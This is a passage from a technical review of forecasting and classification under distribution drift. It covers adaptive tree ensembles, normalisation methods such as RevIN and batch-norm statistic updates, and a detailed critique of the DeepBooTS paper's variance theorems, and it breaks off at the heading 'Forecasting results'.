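5. If the second detector then reports a drift, the background tree replaces the old one.

The test in step 3 is based on the Hoeffding bound and requires a lead of more than √(R² ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of records at the leaf, R is the range of the score and δ is the accepted risk of a mistake. With R = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the required lead is 0.20 after 200 records and 0.06 after 2,000. If two inputs score almost equally, a separate rule eventually allows a split anyway.

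A replacement tree has been trained on few records, so it has high variance, but the other trees' votes reduce the effect of its mistakes. A single model restarted from scratch would have no other votes to do this.

Assis and colleagues compared five adaptive ensembles, each with 100 trees, on 24 artificial streams and 13 real ones. The ensembles predicted each record before learning from it, and the researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. On the artificial streams with sudden or gradual drift, all five recovered to similar scores soon after each change. The differences between them depended on the kind of stream:

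- On simulated loan approvals with sharp cut-off values, Streaming Random Patches scored highest. It gives each tree a fixed random subset of the inputs. An ensemble that chooses split points at random scored lowest, because its splits rarely fell on the cut-offs.
- On SEA, where the class depends on whether the sum of two inputs is below a threshold, Streaming Random Patches was among the worst right after each drift.
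- When 50 clusters of data moved continuously, Leveraging Bagging with standard trees fell further behind as the clusters sped up. At the highest speed it was about 20 points below the rest.

Assis and colleagues attribute the SEA result to trees that were built on now-irrelevant inputs but still have a large vote because of their past accuracy. However, they also say that the same two inputs always matter in SEA and only the threshold changes, so trees that keep a large vote despite an outdated threshold seem a more likely cause. In either case, weights based on past accuracy slowed the response to the drift.

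The study also provides evidence on how much correlation between ensemble members matters. One type of tree, LAST, splits a leaf only when a change detector there signals a change. Early in a stream, all such trees make nearly the same predictions, so their detectors tend to react at similar times and the trees grow alike. Ensembles of LAST trees beat ensembles of standard trees in only about 40 per cent of comparisons on real data. When the trees also considered splitting at regular intervals, that figure was 63 to 75 per cent, depending on what their detectors monitored.

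Assis and colleagues conclude that LAST trees lack diversity, partly because their sizes varied little. But those trees were also very small, averaging 41 nodes against 684 for standard trees in the same forest. Small trees can miss real patterns, so higher bias could explain part of the poor result. Measuring the correlation between the trees' predictions would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't do this.

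High scores on real streams aren't always evidence of adaptation. On a stream of electricity prices, repeating the last label gives an F1 of 84.4 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent for the best ensembles. All five ensembles adapt, so comparing them with each other doesn't show how much better they are than a fixed forest.

These methods need the true class soon after each prediction. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble that adapts without labels. Each member is a network that learns to reproduce normal inputs, and an input it reproduces badly counts as a possible anomaly. The members retrain regularly on windows of recent data, which differ in length. Each member also has a drift detector that compares the member's recent reproduction errors with earlier ones. When enough detectors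 raise an alarm, the system updates the models and resets their windows.

Requiring several alarms protects against a single faulty detector. But like other monitors that use only inputs, the detectors can't detect when the same readings start to correspond to different outcomes.

### One larger model instead of several

The computing power used to train an ensemble could instead train one larger model. Abe and colleagues compared these options with image classifiers. An ensemble of four networks and a single wider network both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set with a natural shift. They also tended to improve on a single small network for the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the shifted ones.

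Ensembles also fitted the pattern described earlier, in which accuracy on ordinary images predicts accuracy on shifted ones. They were more accurate on shifted images, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary images would suggest.

This makes sense if widening a network and averaging several networks both reduce variance, as the results on random features and wide networks suggest. In that case, neither would correct for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The experiments used new photographs and artificial corruptions such as blur, so they mainly tested covariate shift.

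Abe and colleagues also found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, but hardly more than on ordinary images about which the individual networks were equally uncertain. Disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond the individual networks' uncertainty.

The paper limits its conclusions to neural networks and predicts that ensembles of weaker learners will behave differently. It notes that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and still describes ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions.

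More recent work on language models suggests that ensembles have an advantage when data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. Larger models eventually overfitted, but with stronger regularisation, validation loss kept falling as the model grew, towards a fitted limit of 3.43. Adding members to an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models lowered the loss towards a fitted limit of 3.34, and three members were enough to beat the single model's limit.

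The limits are extrapolations, and the largest single model had only 1.4 billion parameters. But the estimated limit for single models varied by at most 0.02 between random seeds, much less than the gap of 0.09.

The pattern also fits the variance formula, which can be written as rv + v(1 − r)/M. Averaging can remove only the second term, which should shrink in proportion to 1/M, and the ensemble's excess loss did so almost exactly. Kim and colleagues average log probabilities, so Adlam and colleagues' result implies that the gain from adding members comes from lower variance, not lower bias.

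The best settings for a single model differed from the best settings for a member of a large ensemble. Members with weaker regularisation and more passes through the data lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27, even though they were individually more overfitted. This is probably the same trade-off as with the shorter training window. If averaging will remove much of the variance, members with less bias and more variance are the better choice.

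Kim and colleagues also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement and beat the limit that single models approach as they grow. This method still requires training the ensemble first.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for when a second model becomes the better use of a limited computing budget. For U tokens of training text, the threshold is about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 arithmetic operations, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations for 100 million tokens. Below the threshold, a larger model or more passes through the data is the better use. This partly reconciles the two sides, since the right choice depends on how much data there is for the available computing power.

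Both language-model studies measured loss on held-out text from the same distribution as the training text, so they didn't test drift. But drift can create the shortage of data that favours ensembles, because a maintainer who discards outdated records has fewer left to train on. Under the rule from Baron and colleagues, cutting the training data to a quarter makes a second model worthwhile at about one-fourteenth of the computing budget needed before the cut.

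## What normalising inputs does under drift

Averaging can't correct an error that every model in an ensemble shares. For example, if electricity demand rises above any level in the models' training data, they may all forecast too low. Normalising the inputs can reduce this kind of bias by rescaling new data to resemble the old, but it can also remove information that the forecast needs.

### Statistics from the training period

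The usual way to standardise a value is to subtract the mean of the training data and divide by their standard deviation. Suppose demand had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 in the training period, and tended to return to its mean. A simple model might learn to predict 0.9 times the last standardised value. In the original units, this means

forecast = 0.9 × last value + 0.1 × 100.

After a value of 110, the model predicts 109. If demand then settles at 200, the model predicts 190. With plenty of training data, every training run would make nearly the same error, so the error is bias. A change of scale causes a similar problem. If the standard deviation grows from 10 to 30, a fluctuation of two of the new standard deviations becomes an input of 6, but inputs beyond 2 were rare in training.

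A linear model at least extrapolates predictably, but a nonlinear network trained on inputs between −2 and 2 could output almost anything for an input of 10. *GAS-Norm* (2024) reports that changes in mean and variance disrupt the forecasts of such networks even in simple settings.

### RevIN step by step

Reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, standardises each look-back window by its own mean and standard deviation instead. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, introduced it as an addition to existing forecasting models. With a window of 100, 102, 104 and 106, it works as follows:

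1. Compute the window's mean, 103, and its standard deviation, 2.58.
2. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which gives −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16.
3. Multiply by a number α and add a number β. The model learns both in training and uses them for every window. Here α is 1 and β is 0, so nothing changes.
4. Give the result to the model, which forecasts the next value on the normalised scale, for example 1.94.
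5. Undo step 3, multiply by 2.58 and add 103. The forecast is 108.

The window 200, 204, 208, 212 has a mean of 206 and a standard deviation of 5.16. Step 2 turns it into the same four numbers, so the model again forecasts 1.94, which step 5 restores to 216. The model has to learn only once how to continue a straight line and can then do so at any level and slope.

In the earlier example, RevIN changes the forecast to

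forecast = 0.9 × last value + 0.1 × mean of the window.

Once the whole window lies near 200, the forecast is about 200 instead of 190. But the training mean is a less noisy estimate of the usual level than the mean of a short window. And if demand is about to return to 100, as it might after a lockdown, the pull towards 100 improves the forecast. RevIN removes that pull. For any linear model, it forces the weights on the past values to add up to 1.

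### One normalised window, two correct answers

Suppose the two windows show the load on two cables of the same type, and safety equipment brings any load above 210 back down to 210 within one time step. The first load continues to 108, but the second falls from 212 to 210. On the normalised scale, the correct forecasts are 1.94 and (210 − 206)/5.16 = 0.77. The model receives the same four numbers in both cases, so it can't produce both forecasts, however flexible it is or however much data it has. If both cases are equally common and training minimises squared error on the normalised scale, the model will predict the average of the two forecasts, 1.36. On the original scale, that is 106.5 for the first cable and 213 for the second, which is above the limit.

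The window determines the outcome exactly in the original units, but in the normalised units the difference between the two outcomes is noise, because no function of the input can predict it.

Normalising can also turn covariate shift into concept shift. Suppose all the training windows lie near 100 and the load later grows to 200. In the original units, the inputs have changed but their relation to the target has not. On the normalised scale, the inputs look the same, but the correct answer has changed from 1.94 to 0.77. A model without RevIN couldn't have learned the limit either, because the training data contains no loads near 210. But a monitor would raise an alarm only if it tracked the original inputs rather than the normalised ones.

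*On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example of a signal that saturates. The objection that too much normalisation makes it harder for a model to recognise genuine changes is about as old as RevIN. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) traces it to work from 2022 and adds that removing the local mean and variance can harm forecasts, especially when a trend or a change of scale persists into the future.

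One remedy is to give the window's mean and standard deviation back to the model as extra inputs. Another is to forecast how they will change. *Frequency Adaptive Normalization For Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting* (2024) removes the strongest periodic components of each window and trains a small network to predict them over the horizon. *GAS-Norm* updates its estimates of the mean and variance as each value arrives, then uses its forecasts of both to denormalise the output. These methods relax the assumption that the horizon will have the same statistics as the window, but they have more to estimate. Berthelier and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found an efficient, lightweight replacement for RevIN.

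### What RevIN makes equal

After step 2, every look-back window has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its distribution keeps the same shape, because subtracting one number and dividing by another can't make a lopsided distribution symmetrical or remove an outlier. The relation between the window and the horizon can still vary, so one window may precede a rise of two standard deviations and another a fall of one.

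Berthelier and colleagues checked this on records of electricity use, solar power and road traffic. They compared windows from the training period with later ones using the energy distance, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. RevIN necessarily reduced the distance between the windows' means and standard deviations to zero. The distance between the whole normalised windows was still 0.64 for electricity, 0.78 for solar power and 0.92 for traffic. They also compared the two periods on how far the mean and spread changed from each window to its horizon, relative to the window's standard deviation. RevIN did not change these distances.

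### Which parts of RevIN help

To find out which parts of RevIN matter, Berthelier and colleagues trained PatchTST, a transformer-based forecaster, with different kinds of normalisation. Standard normalisation used one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training set. They tried RevIN with and without α and β, and computed the training loss either in the original units or on the normalised scale. They tested the models on later dates, both for users (or sensors) in the training data and for new ones. Most results are averages over five random seeds.

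The table gives the mean squared error for new users on later dates, with α and β included. Errors in different datasets have different units.

| Dataset | Window and horizon, in time steps | Standard normalisation | RevIN, loss in original units | RevIN, loss on normalised scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168 and 24 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Electricity | 504 and 504 | 23.04 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
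| Solar | 168 and 24 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Solar | 504 and 504 | 3.59 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| Traffic | 168 and 24 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
| Traffic | 504 and 504 | 6.99 | 8.28 | 8.25 |

RevIN reduced the error on the electricity data by a factor of up to 40, but much of that gain has little to do with drift. Some users consume far more electricity than others, so a single mean and standard deviation can't suit them all. For users already in the training data, for whom the main change is the date, the best version of RevIN reduced the error by a factor of 2.6 to 4.8. Standardising each user separately might have achieved part of that reduction too, but the experiment didn't test this.

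On traffic, RevIN's error was 12 to 18 per cent higher than that of standard normalisation. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that RevIN made the training and later windows less alike, since the distance between them was 0.32 in the raw data and 0.92 after RevIN. But this distance depends on the units. Standard normalisation, which only changes the units, raised it to 1.39 and still gave better forecasts. It seems likelier that RevIN did worse because it removed information about how far the current window is from the road's usual level, which helps with forecasting if traffic tends to return to that level.

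Leaving out the learned numbers α and β made almost no difference, never changing an error in the table by more than 0.01. Berthelier and colleagues explain that α and β can't correct for a change between window and horizon because step 5 undoes whatever step 3 did, so the model has to learn the change anyway. They also tried a version with separate numbers for the output. It lowered the error by 15 per cent on artificial data in which the change was always the same within each group of users, if it started from the correct values. It didn't work on real data, where the change varies from window to window.

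Computing the loss on the normalised scale helped most on the electricity data. In the original units, a window with twice the standard deviation counts four times as much, so the largest consumers dominate training. In the cable example, a loss in the original units would move the model's compromise from 1.36 to 1.01 and give forecasts of 105.6 and 211.2, which is better for the larger load and worse for the smaller one.

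### Outliers and contradictory results

In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) found that RevIN greatly increased the error of DLinear, a linear forecaster, on electricity data. At a horizon of 96 steps, the mean squared error was 13.3 without RevIN and 104.0 with it. They attribute the increase to outliers, which distort the mean and standard deviation. Their alternative, which uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD, the median distance from the median), had an error of 12.9.

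If one value in the earlier window changes from 104 to 400, the mean becomes 177 and the standard deviation 149, while the median is 104 and the MAD is 3. Fu and Yang multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the data are normally distributed. The last column of the table shows a nonlinear method that also starts from the median and MAD.

| Original value | Mean and standard deviation | Median and scaled MAD | Nonlinear |
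|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.52 | −0.90 | −1.10 |
| 102 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.63 |
| 400 | 1.50 | 66.5 | 5.28 |
| 106 | −0.48 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

RevIN makes the three ordinary values almost indistinguishable. Normalising with the median and MAD keeps them distinct but leaves the outlier at 66.5.

Outliers may not fully explain the failure. With a linear model, dividing by the standard deviation and multiplying by it again cancel out except in the model's constant term, so a distorted standard deviation can harm the forecast only through that term. A constant of 0.1, for example, adds 0.26 to the forecast for the original window and 15 to the forecast for the window with the outlier.

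The data may be part of the problem. Fu and Yang measured outliers by dividing the standard deviation of each window by its MAD, and the average ratio on electricity was over 500 million. A ratio that large requires a MAD of almost zero, which means that at least half the values in some windows were nearly identical. Berthelier and colleagues found long constant stretches in their datasets, where missing values had been recorded as zeros. They removed the constant windows and several electricity users with many missing values. When they tested DLinear on familiar users, RevIN with the usual loss ranged from much better than standard normalisation to about 4 per cent worse, far from an eightfold rise in error.

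A few windows probably dominate Fu and Yang's result as well, because the mean absolute error only doubled. The result was also unstable. Their adaptive method chooses between RevIN and a robust version for each dataset, and on electricity it always chose RevIN. Its error should therefore have matched RevIN's 104.0, but it was 127.7 in one set of results and 195.0 in another.

The adaptive method chose RevIN whenever windows often contained a recent abrupt change, on the theory that a more sensitive mean and standard deviation would follow the change. It had the worst average rank of the five methods, at 4.17, while the simple median-and-MAD version had the best, at 2.08. On exchange rates 720 steps ahead, however, DLinear had an error of 0.80 with the simple version and 0.84 with RevIN, but only 0.35 with neither. Fu and Yang point out that a spike may be the beginning of a new regime, in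 which case ignoring it is a mistake. They tested only one forecasting model, so their rankings may not apply to others.

### A nonlinear version

Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *NoRIN*, try to change the shape of the distribution as well. They replace step 2 with

z = ε + δ × arcsinh((x − median)/MAD).

Arcsinh is nearly linear close to zero and grows like a logarithm further out, so it compresses outliers but leaves ordinary values spread out. The last column of the table above uses δ = 1 and ε = 0. A larger δ brings the method closer to ordinary linear scaling, and ε helps correct skewed distributions. The inverse function converts the forecast back to the original units.

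When Zhang and Xiao trained δ and ε together with the forecaster, both moved towards the linear version within a few epochs, and the advantage disappeared. They therefore chose δ and ε in a separate search for the lowest validation error and kept them fixed during training.

The comparison covered six forecasting models, five datasets and three horizons. NoRIN had a lower error than RevIN in 83 of the 90 combinations, and its error was 0.056 lower on average across all 90. About a quarter of the total gain came from a single combination, in which RevIN's error varied wildly between seeds. Many of the other gains were small. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the nonlinear function, because NoRIN also replaces the mean and standard deviation with the median and MAD, and no other method tested made only that replacement.

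NoRIN doesn't preserve the difference between the two cables either. Their windows have medians of 103 and 206 and MADs of 2 and 4, so the formula again turns both into the same four numbers.

### Updating batch-normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers also normalise data between their layers. In batch normalisation, a layer standardises each of its channels (the outputs of one learned filter) across a batch of images. During training, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch. After training, it normally uses fixed averages from the training period, which can become outdated like the mean demand of 100. Replacing them with statistics from new images requires no labels or retraining.

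Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 and argued that it speeds up training by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs as training alters the layers before it. This shift occurs even if the data stay the same, whereas drift is a change in the data and can affect a network with fixed parameters.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) tested new normalisation statistics on ImageNet-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption as CIFAR-10-C to a larger collection of photographs. A standard network, ResNet-50, was 76.1 per cent accurate on clean images and 39.2 per cent accurate on corrupted ones. Using statistics from images with the same corruption raised accuracy on corrupted images to 50.7 per cent, recovering nearly a third of the loss. *Revisiting Batch Normalization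 for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported 48.7 per cent and found that about 32 images were enough for a large improvement.

With very few images, the new statistics are noisy, while the old ones are precise but biased. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend them. If the batch has n images, the blended mean is

N/(N + n) × old mean + n/(N + n) × mean of the batch,

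where N sets how much the old mean counts, as if it came from N images. Let Δ be the distance between the old mean and the true new one, and σ² the variance of the new values. If the n values are independent, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

N²Δ²/(N + n)² + nσ²/(N + n)².

The two terms are the squared bias and the variance of the estimated mean, rather than of the network's predictions. Setting the derivative to zero gives N = σ²/Δ², whatever the size of the batch. With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the best N is 4:

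| Images in the batch | Error, old mean only | Error, batch mean only | Error, blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.028 |

The experiments show a similar pattern. Without blending, the new statistics worked better than the old ones only from about 8 images, and the network improved little after 32. With N = 16, even a single image helped. The formula describes the network only roughly, because the network also uses each channel's variance and computes its statistics over many neighbouring positions in each image. Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

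*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) found that, for a given corruption, normalising later batches with the first batch's statistics worked almost as well as using each batch's own. The benefit therefore comes mostly from measuring the shift, which takes only one good sample. Combining new statistics with an ensemble of ten networks improved the results further. This makes sense if the new statistics mainly reduce bias and averaging the networks reduces variance, although the study didn't measure the two separately.

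### When new statistics make predictions worse

Normalising with new statistics can do harm if the classes change in frequency. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, give an example with two equally common classes, whose values have means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is 0, which misclassifies about 2.3 per cent of cases. If the lower class grows to seven-eighths of the cases, the overall mean falls to −1.5. The old boundary still misclassifies about 2.3 per cent, but moving the overall mean back to 0 shifts the lower class's mean to −0.5 and raises the error to 27 per cent. As with RevIN, the mean contained information, here about how common each class was.

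Burns and Steinhardt saw the same effect on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When all the test images belonged to one class, normalising with statistics computed from those images lowered accuracy to below 50 per cent. Keeping the training statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 batch-normalisation layers prevented most of the loss, probably because the early layers respond to edges and colours, which differ less between classes.

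The method can also fail when the classes stay equally common. Burns and Steinhardt replaced the outer part of each image with a black border. This lowered the average brightness, so normalising with the new statistics brightened the unchanged centre. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.0 per cent with the old statistics and 52.5 per cent with the new ones.

On more natural shifts, the results are weak or negative. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs meant to resemble the original test set, Nado and colleagues found that new statistics lowered accuracy from 62.0 to 58.3 per cent, and Burns and Steinhardt found a fall from 63.2 to 60.9. Part of the loss occurs because networks often train on randomly cropped and flipped images, so statistics from unaltered test images differ from the old ones even without drift. Burns and Steinhardt could prevent this part of the loss by altering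 the test images in the same way when they collected the statistics.

Networks with very large training sets gain little from new normalisation statistics. Schneider and colleagues tested a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and new statistics made it slightly worse on ImageNet-C. Its training data may already have included many blurred and noisy pictures.

Mixed batches are another difficulty, because one mean can't suit several corruptions. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, new statistics lowered the error rate only from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent. Nado and colleagues still found better-calibrated probabilities with up to 19 corruptions in a batch. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) proposes dividing a mixed batch into groups of similar images and normalising each group separately.

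*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that methods based on new statistics become unstable mainly under mixed shifts, small batches and unbalanced classes. These conditions often occur together. Successive frames from a camera, for instance, may all show the same object, so even a large batch can be a poor sample. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) argues that a batch's class variety matters as well as its size, and uses a moving average over past batches to include more classes. A long moving average, like a long training window, reduces noise but responds more slowly when the data change again.

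*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, warns that updating the normalisation statistics alone may not be enough when the data keep changing. Updating them can still be a useful part of a larger method. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that, with batches of 64 images, updated statistics gave better overall performance than fixed ones.

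When images arrive one at a time, another approach is to avoid estimating the new distribution. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) calculate a fixed target for each class from the trained classifier before any new data arrive. They then adjust the network so that selected images move closer to the target of their predicted class. The method had the highest average accuracy on three sets of corrupted images in all 16 test settings with a batch size of one. Because it depends on the network's own predictions, it needs safeguards. It keeps one recent image for each predicted class and resets the network if its predictions for those images collapse.

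## The argument that variance governs concept drift

Forecasters that use RevIN still do badly under drift, and Liang and colleagues conclude in the DeepBooTS paper that variance is the remaining problem. They propose a single network that is meant to work like an ensemble. The paper came out in November 2025, and the AAAI conference proceedings published it in March 2026. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

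1. The validation error of many forecasters rises early in training while training error falls, which is a sign of drift.
2. RevIN steadies the mean of the data but leaves the variance unstable.
3. Expected error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. If noise and bias are fixed, variance determines how much harm drift does.
4. Averaging several models lowers variance without raising bias.

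Ensembles should therefore make forecasts more robust to drift. The premise about averaging is correct under squared loss for separately trained models with the same expected prediction. The other premises have gaps, some of which can be repaired.

### What the rising curves show

Liang and colleagues recorded training and validation errors on Traffic, a dataset from 862 road sensors in California. Validation error rose early for several transformer-based forecasters, but Liang and colleagues report that the problem was smaller with DLinear, a linear model.

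*Minusformer* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same first author, interpreted such curves differently. It reported an early rise in validation error on the same dataset and called it severe overfitting. The two papers also share an equation relating test error to training error, a theorem about variance and a test of deeper networks. The earlier paper concludes that more layers don't increase the risk of overfitting, and the later one draws the same conclusion about concept drift.

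Even the DeepBooTS appendix attributes the rising curves mainly to complex models memorising noise. That would happen without any drift, and it would also explain why a linear model helps, since a simpler model usually fits less noise. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to overfitting to noise and anomalies. Its method leaves uncertain or anomalous time steps out of the training loss, which improved six forecasting models across eight datasets. This supports the noise explanation but doesn't rule out drift, because a time step may also mislead the model if its pattern has since disappeared.

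The early rise in validation error is some evidence for drift. In the example with two features, when the feature learned first had stopped mattering, error on later data rose almost from the start of training. But a large network can fit noise within a few passes through the data, so variance could also cause an early rise. Validation curves for held-out weeks from the training period would help distinguish the two.

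If validation error rises because the model has learned a relation that no longer holds, the added error is bias, and averaging won't remove it. If it rises because the model has fitted noise, the added error is variance, but drift isn't needed to explain it. The argument works best in a third case, in which the model has fitted noise and drift magnifies the resulting error.

### Which variance RevIN leaves unstable

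Liang and colleagues use "variance" in two senses. In their introduction, they say that the variance of the model's predictions controls the degree of drift, but after their first equation, they write that "the variance of the data governs the extent of concept drift".

If the premise about RevIN refers to the spread of values in the look-back window, it is wrong, because RevIN gives every window a standard deviation of 1. Some researchers even worry that RevIN removes too much. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* introduces a version that removes only part of each window's mean and spread, so that the model can still use them to forecast.

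The argument has more charitable readings. One is that the spread can change within a window. Take the values 1, −1, 1, −1, 5, −5, 5, −5. Their standard deviation is 3.6, so after RevIN the first half has a standard deviation of 0.28 and the second half 1.39. Zhang and Xiao describe a method called SAN that normalises shorter slices of the series for this reason. Another is that the spread can change between the window and the horizon, which Berthelier and colleagues count as part of the shift that is hardest to handle.

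The argument best fits a reading in which "variance" means the variance of the predictions between training runs. RevIN multiplies the model's output by the window's standard deviation. If predictions from two runs differ by 0.1 on the normalised scale, they differ by 1 in the original units when the standard deviation is 10, and by 2 when it is 20. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the variance between runs, even though the normalised inputs look the same.

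### How the changed relation disappears

Liang and colleagues set up the problem with two true functions. Outputs follow f₀(X) plus noise before the drift and f_t(X) plus noise after it. But their first equation contains only one true output, written here as m, and one noise term:

variance + squared bias + σ² = E[(Ŷ − Y)²] + 2E[ε(Ŷ − m)].

They label the left side "test error" and the right side "training error", but training error is normally only the first term on the right, and the second is the optimism. In the earlier least-squares example, the equation reads 1.2 = 0.8 + 0.4. The equation compares training error with error on fresh outputs from the same distribution, so it can't show what happens when the distribution changes.

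The new function f_t appears in a later equation for the old model's error. But the next equation, which is meant to give the error after the drift, measures bias against the old distribution. According to the proof of the second theorem, the true function f₀ is unchanged, so the model remains approximately unbiased. This is covariate shift, which is also the term used in the proof.

The proof also switches between the two senses of variance. It first defines a model's variance as the spread of its forecasts over different inputs, but later uses the variance between training runs, which is the one that belongs in the decomposition. Suppose every training run learns the correct relation y = x, and the variance of the inputs grows from 1 to 4. The variance of the forecasts also grows from 1 to 4, but the variance between runs stays at zero. The runs make no error beyond noise, so averaging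 them would not reduce their error.

RevIN's rescaling step can repair this part of the proof. If a window keeps its shape but becomes k times as spread out, the variance between runs becomes k² times as large. With M models, an original variance of v and a correlation of r, averaging lowers the expected error by

k² × v × (1 − r) × (M − 1)/M.

For v = 0.20, r = 0.3, M = 10 and k = 2, the reduction is 0.504, and the variance falls from 0.80 to 0.296. The printed theorem counts the change of scale twice, which would make the reduction 2.016, more than the variance of a single model. The same symbol also stands for the models' weights in the statement and their correlation in the proof. Neither slip changes the direction of the result.

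Suppose the true relation also changes, which gives the previously unbiased models a squared bias of 1. Averaging still lowers the error by 0.504, but that is now 28 per cent of a single model's error beyond noise, down from 63 per cent.

The theorem's practical conclusion therefore holds even when the relation changes, because the ensemble still has a lower expected error than one of its members. But variance no longer determines most of the increase in error. The premise that it does assumes bias stays fixed, and a change from f₀ to f_t generally changes the bias.

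### The network

DeepBooTS is a single network made of a stack of blocks. It works as follows:

1. The network standardises the data and turns each variable's look-back window into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. In each block, an attention layer combines information from different variables. The block subtracts the attention layer's output from its input.
3. A feedforward layer processes what is left, and the block subtracts this layer's output too. The remainder goes to the next block.
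4. Each block also uses the two subtracted parts to produce a forecast. It then subtracts the previous block's running forecast from its own.
5. After the last block, the network adjusts the length of the running forecast if necessary and returns it to the original units.

A gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal to control how much of it passes on. A network with three blocks predicts F₃ − F₂ + F₁, where F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the blocks' own forecasts.

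Liang and colleagues compare this to boosting, in which each new learner corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Boosting usually reduces bias by combining simple predictors into a complex one. The theorem about averaging concerns independent models that predict the same target, so it doesn't apply directly to these blocks.

The subtraction also isn't necessary for boosting. Suppose the target is 100 and the first block predicts 90. Ordinary boosting adds a correction of 10. If the second block has to subtract the first forecast, it must output 190. Alternatively, the first block can learn to output −90 and the second 10, because 10 − (−90) = 100.

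A block can easily reverse the sign of its forecast like this, because the forecast comes from a linear layer whose weights can be positive or negative. A network that adds the forecasts can therefore represent any function that a subtracting network can. If the starting weights are equally likely to have either sign, as is standard, the two versions should also train equally well, apart from chance differences.

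### The third theorem

The third theorem is supposed to show that subtraction reduces variance. It assumes that every block's forecast has variance v and that any two have covariance rv. Half the blocks enter with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. If there are h pairs, A is the sum of the positive half divided by h and B is the same for the negative half, then

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

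The printed proof subtracts the covariance only once. With all the weights set to 1, the results are:

- **Correct variance:** 2v(1 − r)/h
- **Variance as printed:** 2v/h + rv(1 − 2/h)
- **Upper bound in the theorem:** 2v(1 + r)/h

The table uses v = 1 and r = 0.5.

| Pairs of blocks | Correct variance | Variance as printed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
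| 8 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

According to the theorem, the variance is strictly below the bound. For positively correlated blocks, the printed expression reaches the bound at four pairs and exceeds it with more. Restoring the missing factor of 2 keeps the variance below the bound for any number of pairs.

The subtraction that removes the variance also removes the forecast. If every block predicts 100 on average, A and B both average 100 and their difference averages 0. A predictor that always outputs 0 has no variance either, but it is useless for forecasting demand. The paper compares subtraction with addition, but A + B averages 200, and doubling a forecast quadruples its variance. This explains much of the apparent advantage of subtraction.

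Liang and colleagues do require the signed weights to add up to 1, which would preserve the average forecast. Equal weights can't meet this condition when the number of blocks is even. With five blocks, the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1 do meet it. But for any weights w that add up to 1,

variance = v(1 − r) × the sum of w² + rv.

In the example, combining five blocks with alternating signs gives a variance of 3.0, compared with 1 for a single block and 0.6 for a plain average of all five. The proof avoids this increase by dividing the forecast by h, but the paper's forecast formula and pseudocode omit this division. If the blocks are interchangeable, equal positive weights give the lowest variance.

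Negative weights also break the guarantee from the ambiguity decomposition, which the paper uses to motivate its design. Suppose two blocks predict 10 and 12, with weights of 2 and −1, so the combined forecast is 8. If the true value is 11, each block's squared error is 1, but the combined forecast's is 9.

The blocks in a trained DeepBooTS network are not interchangeable, because they learn together to make one good forecast. This is why the network can forecast well despite the problems with the theorem. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks are interdependent, and add that an ensemble of highly correlated models has no significant advantage over a single one. They say that their analysis gives only an "ideal upper bound" on the variance, but a bound derived for interchangeable blocks need not hold for blocks that depend on each other.

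### Forecasting results

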